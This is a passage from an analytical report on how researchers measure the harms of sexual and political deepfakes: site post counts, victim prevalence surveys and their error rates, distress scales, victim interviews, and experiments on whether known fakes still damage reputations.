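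Gₜ = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + … + wₖXₖₜ)

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, the X's are the numbers in the other sections, and the weights w are not negative and add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section gets 200 posts a week and two other sections get 100 and 300. Giving each of the other sections a weight of one half reproduces the 200. After the event, the other sections rise to 120 and 320, so the deepfake section should have reached 220 without the event. If it actually gets 300, the estimated effect is 80 posts a week, rather than the full increase of 100.

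The average gap was an increase of 737 posts a week on Website A, 103 on Website B's section for AI-generated material, and 3,294 on 4chan's request board. Website B's sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change.

To judge whether such gaps could be chance, the researchers repeated the analysis on each of the other sections as if the events had affected it, and compared the gaps. On all three sites, the deepfake section had the largest gap relative to how closely its control had matched it beforehand. For 4chan this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test included only ten sections, so any one of them had a one-in-ten probability of ranking first by chance.

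The timing raises doubts about the cause. Posts on Website A began to exceed the control in mid-March, around a British deadline for sites to assess illegal content and well before the House vote. 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April and was still recovering when the House voted. The method also assumes that the events did not affect the comparison sections. If users moved from those sections to the deepfake one, the control would fall as the deepfake section rose, and the gap between them would count those posts twice. The study gives good reason to doubt that the two events reduced deepfake activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they increased it.

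One post on Website B can hold a few images or thousands, so the number of extra images can't be worked out from the 103 extra posts. Posts on 4chan are mostly requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Posters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate, and most targets seemed to be private individuals, women whom a search for politicians' names can't find.

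### From volume to harm

These counts don't measure whether anyone was distressed. Rochel reports that Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and one of the women targeted, said people had undressed them against their will. Other people in the same audits may not know the pages exist. A separate question, about chilling effects, is whether exposure drives politicians out of public life.

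Counting items also gives each one equal weight. The 3 million Grok images range from an adult in swimwear to the sexual abuse of a child. Even identical pictures can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether they go unseen on an obscure site or are posted in a class chat.

Harm also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of images. If person i appears in nᵢ images and suffers harm hᵢ(nᵢ), the total harm is the sum of the h's, but a count of images gives only the sum of the n's. Suppose the first image of someone does 10 units of harm and each further one adds 0.1. A thousand images of one actor then do about 110 units of harm, while one image each of a thousand pupils does 10,000. These numbers are invented, and each further image might instead do more harm than the last. A woman who could shrug off one picture may find the fiftieth unbearable when she realises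 that somebody is making them every day. Researchers have to ask the people in the pictures to learn which pattern is closer to the truth.

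## Surveying victims and measuring their distress

Surveys can estimate the prevalence of sexual deepfake abuse (the share of a population that experienced it in a stated period) and measure victims' distress. The prevalence estimates are fragile because the abuse is rare. The distress figures are hard to interpret because some victims were already distressed before anyone made a deepfake of them.

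### An apparent rise from 2% to 7%

In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries for researchers at Google and RMIT University in Melbourne, and 2.2% reported that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. In November 2026 a team led by RMIT published a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% of them had experienced such abuse since turning 18. The problem may have tripled in three years, but these two surveys can't establish that.

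The 2.2% figure is low because the question behind it was narrow. The 2023 survey asked people who reported a digitally altered sexual image of themselves whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The figure counts only those who answered yes to both. It leaves out people depicted in still pictures, which are what nudify apps mostly produce, and anyone who didn't know how the video was made.

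*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same survey but reported answers to a broader question. In it, 8.0% of respondents said that somebody had digitally altered their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. The same respondents therefore yield 2.2% or 8.0%, depending on the wording, and the 7% from November 2026 falls between the two. The November 2026 study counted images that somebody had created or altered with AI, shared, or threatened to release, apparently without limiting them to video.

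The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mistakenly describes the 2.2% as people of whom somebody had generated intimate images. Only 1.2% reported that. The 2.2% also includes people who reported sharing or threats.

The samples also differ. Britain was not among the ten countries, and Australia had the highest rate of the ten. Australia's figure roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.7%, but the wording changed there too. The surveys may also be closer in date than their publication years suggest. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, a project page for what appears to be the same research, dates the project to 2024. If respondents answered then, the 7% excludes anything that happened with Grok on X.

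An older survey casts further doubt on a simple upward trend. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Over 14% of them said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The earliest of the three surveys therefore has the highest figure, presumably because its question also covered ordinary photo editing. Victims often can't tell whether someone used AI or Photoshop to make an image.

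To detect a trend, researchers would have to repeatedly ask similar samples the same question about the past 12 months. A question about experiences "since you turned 18" covers four years for a 22-year-old and 52 for a 70-year-old. Umbach and colleagues nevertheless found that about 33% of people under 35 reported image-based sexual abuse, real or synthetic, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 or over. Either most of the abuse is recent and aimed at young people, or older people have forgotten some of what happened to them.

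### Why men report more of it

In the November 2026 study, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated abuse. Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. The higher rate among men is surprising because women are the great majority of people in the public images that researchers have counted.

Extortion probably explains part of the difference. In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.8% of women said that somebody had threatened to share a deepfake of them. An extortionist sends the picture to the victim, and perhaps to a few friends, so it never reaches the websites that researchers search. Flynn and colleagues interviewed a man they call Lincoln, who refused when a stranger tried to get him to undress on a video call. The stranger then made a fake nude from a shirtless photograph on Lincoln's Facebook page, demanded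 money, and sent the picture to one of Lincoln's friends when he didn't pay.

Jokes between men may explain some of the rest. One perpetrator in the same study made fake images of male friends having sex with other men, for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Famous women account for a large share of the public images but are unlikely to fill in polling companies' surveys. Women may also be less likely than men to find out about a picture of themselves, because an extortionist or a practical joker has to show it to the target, while someone who makes it for his own use does not.

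### Teenagers

ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. More than one in four cases of image-based abuse involved AI. As among adults, males were targeted more often than females when AI was involved, although females experienced more online sexual victimisation overall.

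According to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026), at least one in 25 teenagers had experienced AI-related online sexual victimisation before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. This is a useful measure of how many teenagers are victims or close friends of one, but it doesn't measure the prevalence of victimisation, because several people can answer yes about the same victim. If a class of 25 has one victim with four close friends in the class, five pupils (20%) would answer yes, although only one (4%) is a victim.

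Estimates of how many American teenagers have been victims differ by a factor of six. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the child-protection organisation Thorn found a rate of 6% among 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Steel surveyed 557 people aged 13 to 17, and 36.3% said that somebody had made a sexual AI image of them without consent (*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, 2026). Steel's figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the gap. More than half of Steel's respondents (55.3%) said they had used nudify software to make at least one image. Either these apps have become ordinary among American teenagers, or many respondents understood the questions loosely or didn't take them seriously.

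### Mistaken answers

Surveys of rare experiences have a problem that surveys of common ones mostly escape. Nearly everybody who answers has not had the experience, so even a low error rate among them can produce more false yeses than true ones. If v is the true share of victims, s the share of victims who say yes, and f the share of everyone else who say yes by mistake, the share who say yes is

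y = v × s + (1 − v) × f

Suppose 2% of people are victims and all of them say so, while 3% of the others answer yes because they misread the question or were clicking through to get paid. Then y is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, and about 60% of the people who said yes are not victims. (All these numbers are invented.)

Some respondents report abuse by mistake. Umbach and colleagues invited people who had reported abuse to describe it in their own words, and had to discard comments such as "I have not experienced any of the above", even though YouGov had already removed bots and people who answered implausibly fast.

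If researchers have an estimate of f, they can work backwards:

v = (y − f) ÷ (s − f)

If 7% of respondents say yes and every victim answers truthfully, then 6.1% are victims if 1% of non-victims wrongly say yes, and 4.1% are victims if 3% do. Researchers can estimate this error rate by adding a question to which nobody can truthfully answer yes, such as whether somebody has altered their picture with an app that doesn't exist. The estimate will be rough, since some people will confuse the invented app with a real one, but it is better than assuming that the error rate is zero.

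Errors could even create a difference between the sexes. Suppose 3% of men and 3% of women are victims, and 7% of the other men but only 1% of the other women answer yes by mistake. Then 9.8% of men and 4.0% of women would report abuse, which is close to the result of the November 2026 study. There is no evidence that men were that careless, and the extortion figures suggest that some of the gap is real. Error alone could explain Steel's result only if the error rate were even higher. If the true rate were Thorn's 6%, about a third of the teenagers who were not victims would have had to answer yes.

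Some real victims also decline to answer. In the 2023 survey, 3.0% of Americans chose "prefer not to say" for every question about victimisation, and the researchers counted them as respondents but not as victims. This is reasonable, but they outnumber the 2.3% of Americans who reported being deepfake victims. If everyone who declined had been a deepfake victim, the American figure would have been 5.3%.

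False yeses also distort the distress figures. Suppose real victims average 10 points on a distress scale and everyone else averages 5. If 60% of the people who answered yes are not victims, that group will average 7, and the apparent effect of the abuse will shrink from five points to two.

### Victims who never find out

People can't report a picture they don't know exists. One way to look for these victims is to ask perpetrators. One perpetrator told Flynn and colleagues that his group had given little thought to the woman's side because they "didn't really assume that it was going to come back to her".

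In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied people who make, share or view these images. The researchers asked 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States how many times they had done specific things, such as showing someone a fake nude of another adult without permission (Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). The attitudes survey by Henry and colleagues also had 7,231 respondents in the same countries, so these were probably the same people, and perhaps also the people in the November 2026 study.

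In all, 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. Another 1.4% had done so with altered images that didn't involve AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. Since some perpetrators don't know whether their own images were made with AI, we can hardly expect their victims to know. The 3.2% appears to be weighted by population, and so to reflect mostly Americans, because the simple average of the national rates (6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States) is 4.1%.

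Suppose each perpetrator has targeted m different people, none of whom share a perpetrator, and that all of them belong to the population surveyed. The share of people targeted is then

3.2% × m

If each perpetrator had one target, 3.2% of people would be victims, fewer than the 7% who say they are. If each had five, 16% would be victims, and more than half of them wouldn't know. We can't tell from the survey which is right, because it counted how often people acted, and many of those acts may have had the same target.

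The calculation also leaves out extortionists who live in other countries, and it includes perpetrators whose only target was a film star. Some people will not admit to what may be a crime. Also asking perpetrators how many different people they have done this to, and how many of those people know, would help a good deal.

The perpetrators' answers support one odd result from the victims. Among those who had shared images, 56% reported sharing images of men and 41% reported sharing images of women. An independent sample would provide stronger confirmation, because careless answers from the same panel could affect both results.

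These prevalence figures all combine content that someone believed with content that nobody believed. A respondent whose employer thought a picture was real counts the same as one whose whole audience knew it was fake.

### Symptom scales

Psychologists have several short questionnaires that people can fill in without a clinician. Respondents rate how often or how badly they have had each symptom, and the researcher adds up the ratings.

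| Scale | Items and period | Range | Common cut-off | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K6 | 6 items, past 30 days | 0–24 | 13 for serious distress | General distress, such as feeling nervous, hopeless or worthless |
| K10 | 10 items, past 30 days | 10–50 | 22 for high and 30 for very high distress in Australian statistics | The same in more detail |
| PHQ-9 | 9 items, past 2 weeks | 0–27 | 10 for probable depression | Depression, including sleep, appetite and thoughts of self-harm |
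| PCL-5 | 20 items, past month | 0–80 | 31 to 33 for probable post-traumatic stress disorder | Unwanted memories, avoidance, negative mood and jumpiness after a stressful event |
| IES-R | 22 items, past 7 days | 0–88 | Often 33 | Intrusion, avoidance and hyperarousal linked to a named event |

Each K6 answer scores from 0 ("none of the time") to 4 ("all of the time"). A woman who answers "some of the time" (2) to four items and "most of the time" (3) to the other two scores 14, which is above the cut-off. If she had answered "some of the time" to all six, she would score 12 and the researcher would record no serious distress. Cut-offs are useful for deciding whom to refer for help, but a study of harm should also report average scores, because it loses information if it reports only how many people reached the cut-off.

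K6, K10 and PHQ-9 measure distress regardless of its cause. Everyone can answer the same questions, so researchers can compare victims with other people, but a victim's score may reflect a divorce or a lost job. Respondents answer PCL-5 and IES-R about a particular event, such as discovering the picture. The scores therefore relate more closely to that event, but people who have had no such event cannot answer. Researchers can ask them about their worst recent experience instead, but they would then be comparing the effects of a fake nude with those of a car crash or a bereavement.

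The standard American diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. It is debatable whether a sexual deepfake counts as sexual violence under that definition. A high PCL-5 score after a deepfake shows that the person has symptoms of the disorder, but it should not be reported as a diagnosis.

All five scales are likely to miss some of the harm, because a person can feel deeply humiliated and still sleep, eat and work normally. Julie Yukari spoke of shame after Grok users digitally undressed her, but PCL-5 mentions shame in only one item, alongside fear, horror, anger and guilt.

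### Impact checklists

A checklist of possible feelings or harms, on which respondents tick those that followed from the abuse, can be closer to their experience. Almost 87% of the victims in the November 2026 study reported at least one impact, such as on their wellbeing, relationships, work or finances. In the 2023 survey, 61.4% of people who had suffered any kind of image-based sexual abuse ticked at least one harm, and 33.4% ticked harm to their mental health.

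It would be a mistake to conclude from this that fakes do more damage than real images. The share of people who tick at least one item depends on how many items there are. If people tick each of k items with probability q, and the ticks are independent, the share is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If respondents have an independent 10% chance of choosing each item, about 65% will choose at least one from a list of ten and 88% from a list of twenty, although nobody is any worse off. Real answers tend to cluster, so a longer list would raise the figure by less than this, but would still raise it.

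The list in the 2023 survey also had no box for "no impact". Umbach and colleagues coded 274 answers that people wrote under "other", and 74% of these described no impact. One Dutch woman explained that the man had kept the footage to himself, so she didn't think it was a problem. People in her position had to write a comment, skip the question or tick something that didn't quite apply. Umbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Henry and others in which 38.9% of 957 victims reported neutral or positive feelings, such as being flattered or finding it funny, which a checklist of only bad outcomes would miss.

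Ticking an item on a list doesn't show how severe the distress was. Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings in the 2023 survey, and some of that annoyance will have passed the same day. Respondents were also describing their "most significant" experience, so their answers are a poor guide to a typical incident, and multiplying them by the number of incidents would overstate the harm. It would be better to ask, for each item a person ticks, how bad it was from 0 to 10 and how many weeks it lasted.

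### What victims describe in interviews

In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes, 11 women and four men, and ten perpetrators. Symptom scales would have captured much of what the victims described, including anxiety, depression and heavy drinking. The interviews also show which part of the distress depended on belief, something that scales mostly cannot show.

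Some of the distress clearly didn't depend on anyone believing the content was real. A woman the study calls Poppy felt violated, exposed and betrayed when she saw pictures that appeared to show her, though she knew they were not of her. In other cases, people were deceived. Taylor found her face on a fake account on OnlyFans, a site known for paid sexual content. When she told one of her managers that the account wasn't hers, he replied that he had thought it was a side hustle.

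Many of the victims' fears lie between these two. Ashanti worried that an employer's background check might turn up the picture and that she would have to explain it. Zara's friend threatened to make nudes of her, and she couldn't see how she would prove that they were fake. Both women feared that somebody would believe a fake picture of them was real. That fear was enough to make them suffer even if nobody believed it, and in Zara's case even if nobody had made a picture. Flynn and colleagues identify the burden of proving that an image is fake as a harm specific to sexual deepfakes.

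A victim's fear that viewers will believe the content doesn't fit neatly into the formula H = f(b) + g, where b is the change in viewers' belief, because b can be zero while the victim expects it to be large. If every viewer knew the content was fake, as the inclusion rule supposes, Poppy's sense of violation would presumably remain. Ashanti's dread of the background check would shrink once she knew that employers wouldn't be fooled, though she might still hate the thought of them looking. Researchers should record the fear of being believed separately, because a label that viewers trust could relieve it but would do little for victims' other distress.

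A survey could separate the distress that depends on viewers' beliefs from the distress that doesn't by asking, "If everyone who saw the picture had known for certain that it was fake, how much would it have upset you?" on the same 0 to 10 scale as the original question. If a victim gives 9 for what happened and 6 for the imagined version, about two thirds of the distress doesn't depend on what viewers believe. That fraction is only a rough estimate, because people are not very good at predicting how they would have felt.

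The interviews can't show how common any of this is. A recruitment company sent invitations to people in its database, 33 said they were eligible, and 25 took part. This left out anyone who had never learned of a picture, and probably those who found the subject unbearable.

### Are fake images less distressing than real ones?

A fake might distress its victim less than a real image because it doesn't reveal the person's actual body and the victim can truthfully deny it. But it might be as distressing or more so, because someone who has never taken an intimate photograph can still become a victim, a perpetrator can invent a scene far more degrading than anything that happened, and a truthful denial may not work. Samantha Smith found the Grok picture of her as violating as a real one, but she was not rating two experiences on a scale.

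Flynn and colleagues compared their victims' accounts with existing research on real images and found much overlap: anxiety, shame, strained relationships, loss of control, and blame from others. They conclude that the harms of deepfakes extend beyond those of other image-based abuse. The interviews show an additional kind of harm, the burden of proof, but they can't establish that the total harm is greater because Flynn and colleagues didn't interview a matching group of people whose real images had been shared.

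By contrast, members of the general public in the 2023 survey thought that sharing real images deserved slightly more punishment than sharing deepfakes, by 0.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. Most of them had experienced neither, so their answers are moral judgements about the crimes.

A better comparison would use the same distress scale, in the same survey, for people victimized with only synthetic images, people victimized with only real ones, and people victimized with neither. These groups are hard to separate because many victims experience more than one type of image abuse. In the 2023 survey, 22.6% of all respondents had experienced at least one type and 13.9% had experienced at least two, so about six in ten victims had experienced more than one. Seven of the ten perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had also misused real images. Some material is also both real and fake, as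 when one perpetrator said that he had taken real sexual pictures of a woman and altered them to look worse.

Victims of real and fake images would also differ in other ways that affect distress. Suppose ex-partners share most of the real images and strangers make most of the fakes. Victims of real images might then score higher because of the betrayal, even if the kind of image made no difference. Researchers would need to compare victims whose perpetrators and audiences are similar. Until somebody does this, it is defensible to say that fakes can cause the same kinds of distress as real images, but nobody knows whether they cause less, as much or more on average.

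### Distress that was there before

Researchers can measure victims' distress more easily than they can determine how much of it the images caused. To determine that, they need a comparison group of similar people who were not exposed.

Umbach and colleagues summarise two studies of this kind, both about image-based abuse in general. Ruvalcaba and Eaton found that psychological wellbeing differed between victims and non-victims among women, but not among men. Gassó and colleagues found that women whose images had been shared were over twice as likely as other women to show depression, anxiety and general psychological problems. Male victims were over five times as likely as other men to show general psychological problems, but no more likely to show depression or anxiety. The results for men conflict, perhaps partly because few men were affected or because the studies used different scales.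 The review *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)* also links such abuse to anxiety and depression.

A link of this kind can arise even if the images have no effect. Suppose 30% of people under 35 and 10% of older people reach the K6 cut-off, whether or not they are victims. If 60% of victims and 25% of the comparison group are under 35, then 22% of victims and 15% of the others will reach it. This seven-point difference comes entirely from age, and researchers can remove it by comparing people of the same age. They should also compare people of the same sexual orientation, since 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents in the 2023 survey had experienced image abuse, compared with 20.5% of others.

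Prior distress is harder to deal with. Someone who is depressed may remember bad experiences more readily and be more willing to call an ambiguous one abuse. Perpetrators may also pick people who are already isolated. An abusive partner can both cause the distress and make the images. Stella, another woman Flynn and colleagues interviewed, saw the fakes her ex-partner made as an extension of his control over her. Almost half of the perpetrators in the 2023 survey were current or former partners. Victims like Stella should be compared with people whose abusive partners made no images. Comparing them with people in happy relationships would count all the distress caused by the abusive relationship as harm from the fakes.

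The best remedy is to measure distress before anything happens and follow people over time. Suppose that people who later become victims average 8 on the K6 at the start and 11 a year later, while the comparison group goes from 5 to 5.5. A survey done only at the end of the year would find a gap of 5.5 points, but 3 of those points were there at the start, so the estimated effect is 2.5 points. Such studies are expensive. If 1% of people become victims in a year, researchers have to follow 10,000 people to observe 100 new victims, and some of those victims won't find out about the content before the follow-up survey.

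### How long it lasts

The distress scales cover between one week and one month, while the surveys cover any abuse since the age of 18. A person who was suicidal six years ago and has recovered will score as well as anyone else today. Correlating current scores with lifetime abuse therefore misses distress that has passed.

The duration of distress can matter more than its peak. Someone who scores 8 points above her usual level for four weeks accumulates 32 point-weeks of distress, while someone who scores 2 points above hers for a year accumulates 104. In a survey during the first month, the first person would appear far worse off.

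Sexual deepfakes may be especially prone to the second pattern, because victims can seldom be sure that every copy is gone. Flynn and colleagues borrow the word "omnipresence" from McGlynn and others, who described how image-based abuse keeps intruding on victims' lives. Kim, who worked with children in a small town, told interviewers that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". Her distress could rise again if somebody reposted the picture years later, and a six-month study would miss it.

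People tend to misremember when events happened, and how they feel now affects how they remember feeling at the time. Short, repeated questionnaires are therefore more reliable than a single interview about the past decade, although each one reminds the victim of what happened.

### Asking without adding to the harm

Respondents in the 2023 survey learned its topic before they agreed to take part, could refuse any sensitive question, and received details of support services in their own country at the end. Flynn and colleagues offered interviews by audio only, because asking people to discuss the misuse of their image on camera would have been insensitive. They also matched interviewers and participants by gender where they could.

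These precautions matter because the researcher may be the first person to hear about the abuse. In the 2023 survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody. In the Australian survey of teenagers, 18.7% of victims had told an AI system, while 13.2% had reported the abuse to a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. Records from the police and helplines would therefore miss most of these victims.

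Some of the questions oblige researchers to act on certain answers. The last item of PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, and researchers who include it need a plan for respondents who report such thoughts nearly every day. Such a plan is difficult to carry out in an anonymous survey, and one option is to use PHQ-8, which leaves the item out. Researchers who survey children may also have a legal duty to report abuse, and they have to tell the children so before asking.

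The order of questions affects both the data and the respondents. If people fill in the K6 straight after describing a sexual deepfake of themselves, the description may raise their scores, while the comparison group gets no such reminder. Putting the scale first avoids this. None of these measurements requires anyone to see the pictures again, and researchers should not ask victims to send them.

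## Measuring reputational cost

A colleague who has seen a fake nude of a woman may stop inviting her to meetings without telling her why. Measuring this harm requires experiments on the people judging her, who are randomly assigned to see the fake or not.

PsyPost reports that in a survey of perpetrators by Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 26% of those who had shared AI-made sexual images and 22% of those who had created them said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. These figures don't measure whether they succeed when the audience knows the image is fake.

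### How people can think less of someone over a known fake

Psychologists have studied one route in detail, the continued influence effect, in which information tends to keep affecting people's judgement after they learn that it is false. According to a common explanation described by Spearing and colleagues, people build a mental account of an event, and a correction can leave a gap in it. If a video names the driver in a hit-and-run and a fact-checker then rejects the video, nobody knows who was driving. People find the gap uncomfortable, so they keep using the discredited name.

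Viewers who know that somebody made a fake nude with an app need no further explanation for it, but the image can still harm the woman's reputation by association. A colleague may feel embarrassed whenever she speaks in a meeting, and avoid her without deciding to. Other people may blame her for being targeted because they think she posted too many photographs or made an enemy.

Ridicule works best when the fake is obvious. Researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found that most of the political deepfakes they analysed were not meant to mislead viewers, and some satirised politicians with absurd humour. Such a video might make voters take a politician less seriously without changing how honest they think the politician is, so a questionnaire should measure respect as well as trust.

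People also act on what they expect others to think. A shop owner may know that a picture of his assistant is fake, and not mind it himself, but move her away from the counter because of how he expects customers to react. If he expects them to snigger whether or not they think the picture is real, the harm doesn't depend on belief. If he moves her because he expects them to think it is real, the harm depends on a belief he attributes to them, perhaps wrongly.

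Continued influence is an awkward case for the definitions used so far. Suppose a viewer knows that a video of an official taking a bribe is fake, but comes away suspecting that he does take bribes. The effect meets the fourth condition of the inclusion rule, because it would remain if everyone knew the video was fake. But it isn't harm without belief in the strict sense, because the viewer thinks that the bribe, or something like it, happened. Association, blame and ridicule don't require the viewer to think so. Researchers who ask participants only whether the official is guilty can therefore find continued influence but miss the other effects.

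### Fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky tested continued influence directly. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a hidden camera seemed to catch John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. A control group saw a real version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words, so they had no particular reason to think Carter guilty or innocent.

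The third experiment, in Britain, used a newer kind of fake, which the researchers generated from a three-minute recording of an actor. In it, an invented vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confessed to her followers that somebody had seen her eating meat. In all three experiments, some participants first read a warning that the particular video they would see was a deepfake. After watching, everyone rated how sure they were that the person had done it, on the same −3 to +3 scale they used for fakeness.

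| Average guilt rating | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.40 | −0.29 | No such group |
| Confession, no warning | No such group | 2.14 | 2.00 (real video) |
| Deepfake with specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Warned viewers who said it was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The second experiment gives the best estimate of how much a warning helps, because it has both a control group and an unwarned group. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.14 + 0.29 = 2.43 points. With the warning, it raised the rating by 0.62 + 0.29 = 0.91 points, so about 37% of the effect remained. That percentage is very approximate because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each.

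The last row of the table matters most for disbelieved content. It covers 52 people in the first experiment, 47 in the second (including some who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist) and 30 in the third. In each experiment, about half of them explained their verdict by pointing to what the person had said in the video. The people in this row were self-selected, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of whole groups.

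The table shows that in the first experiment, the warned viewers who called the video fake had the same average as the whole warned group, so the 23 who didn't call it fake must also have averaged about 0.87. Oddly, recognising the fake apparently made no difference to how guilty Carter seemed. It did make a difference in the third experiment, where the 20 warned viewers who didn't call the video fake must have averaged about 1.6, compared with 0.67 for the 30 who did. Either the first result is due to chance in a small sample, or many participants in that experiment didn't think the question about guilt had much to do with whether the video was real.

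Only the first experiment included a rating of the person's standing. Participants rated Carter's fitness to hold a public position, and Clark and Lewandowsky reversed the scale so that higher scores meant less fit. Warned viewers of the deepfake scored 1.45 and the control group 0.13. This gap of 1.32 points is about as large as the gap in guilt scores, as one would expect if people judged him unfit because they thought he had taken the money. The experiment can't show whether the video would have damaged Carter among people who were sure he hadn't taken it.

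### Fiction and remaining doubt

Participants knew only what the researchers told them about Carter, and the video was the only part of the story that bore on his guilt. Viewers of a crime drama accept that the villain is guilty even though they know he is played by an actor, and some participants may have treated the confession the same way, as a clue to how the story was supposed to go. Clark and Lewandowsky call the set-up a "nested fiction" and accept that it may explain part of the effect. They add that no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about it, but this is only mildly reassuring, since people who misread a task seldom mention it in their explanations.

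Spearing and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake video in which a podcast guest said she had seen the accident and recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. A control group only read about the accident. Warnings clearly lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment, even a warning combined with a voiceover that discredited the witness cut the deepfake's effect by only about half.

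With samples of this size, chance is not a plausible explanation. The wording of the warning is a bigger problem. It told viewers that somebody had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". Suppose a viewer takes "likely" to mean 80%, and would trust the witness completely if the video were real. Suppose too that someone who hadn't seen the video would put the chance that Whittaker was the driver at 1%. The warned viewer should then put it at

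0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

or about 21%. A perfectly reasonable person would thus end up more suspicious than the control group. Some of the guilt that survived the warning may be this kind of remaining doubt, which is a form of belief. The researchers chose the word "likely" because real labels are seldom certain, which makes the experiment more realistic but worse at isolating harm without belief.

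The scoring in the first experiment may also have widened the gap. Half of the guilt score came from written answers, and an answer that didn't mention Whittaker counted as −3, the same as "definitely not". People who had never heard anyone accuse him had little reason to mention him. However, the researchers report that the rating questions alone gave comparable results. The second experiment used only rating questions.

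The video accuses Whittaker, but he never appears in it, so the experiment measures harm to a third party rather than to the person depicted.

Spearing and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising, because corrections often do repair people's impressions of a person. They suggest that the accusation in their study was harder to correct because it concerned one unsolved incident, which left the kind of gap described above. If they are right, continued influence should be strong for fake confessions and accusations and weak for fake nudes. A researcher who applied the 37% from Carter's case to sexual deepfakes would be using a figure that came from a different mechanism.

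### Politicians whom viewers already knew

Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber tested deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova, they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, apparently sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

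Participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps partly because critics' ratings couldn't fall much further. If somebody already rates Pelosi at 5 out of 100, that rating can't drop by more than five points. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they didn't find it any more believable.

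The fact-checks are the most informative part. Participants who read a point-by-point refutation straight after the video found it even less believable than the others did, but their opinion of the politician didn't recover. The researchers decided who read the refutation, so participants didn't select themselves into the more skeptical group. If lowering belief doesn't reduce the damage, belief probably wasn't causing much of it. This is better evidence of harm without belief than the guilt ratings are, because participants were judging a real person rather than guessing how a story ends.

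The study has weaknesses too. Few viewers seem to have believed the videos, so the fact-checks had little belief to remove, and the benefit of removing it might have been too small to detect. The word "believable" is also ambiguous. Someone may distrust a clip because they think the footage is fake, or because they think it is real but the politician is being insincere. Finally, the comparison group watched a genuine speech. If that speech won the politician some sympathy, that would explain part of the gap between the groups. Adding a group that watched nothing would have shown how large that part was.

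*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) was more hopeful about fact-checks. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. The two results may be compatible. A sex or corruption scandal is easy to believe of a politician, so a fact-check has a lot of false belief to correct. Almost nobody was likely to believe that Pelosi supported the rioters, so most of any harm that video did would not have depended on belief, and a fact-check couldn't have undone it. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same fact-checks to viewers of a plausible and an implausible fake.

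The earlier *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) compared how 1,187 Americans and Dutch people judged plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat, though its published summary mentions no fact-checks. The implausible deepfakes were less credible but did more damage to the politician's standing, so ranking fakes by credibility can give the opposite order to ranking them by harm. The result doesn't show that disbelief makes a fake more harmful, because implausible statements are usually also more outrageous, and the outrage could account for the extra damage.

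The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the final survey, five days after the first. That is encouraging for a politician who is targeted by one video in an experiment and has months until the next election, but less so for somebody with a job interview the next morning or a woman whose colleagues share the same fake picture of her every few weeks.

### Blame for having been targeted

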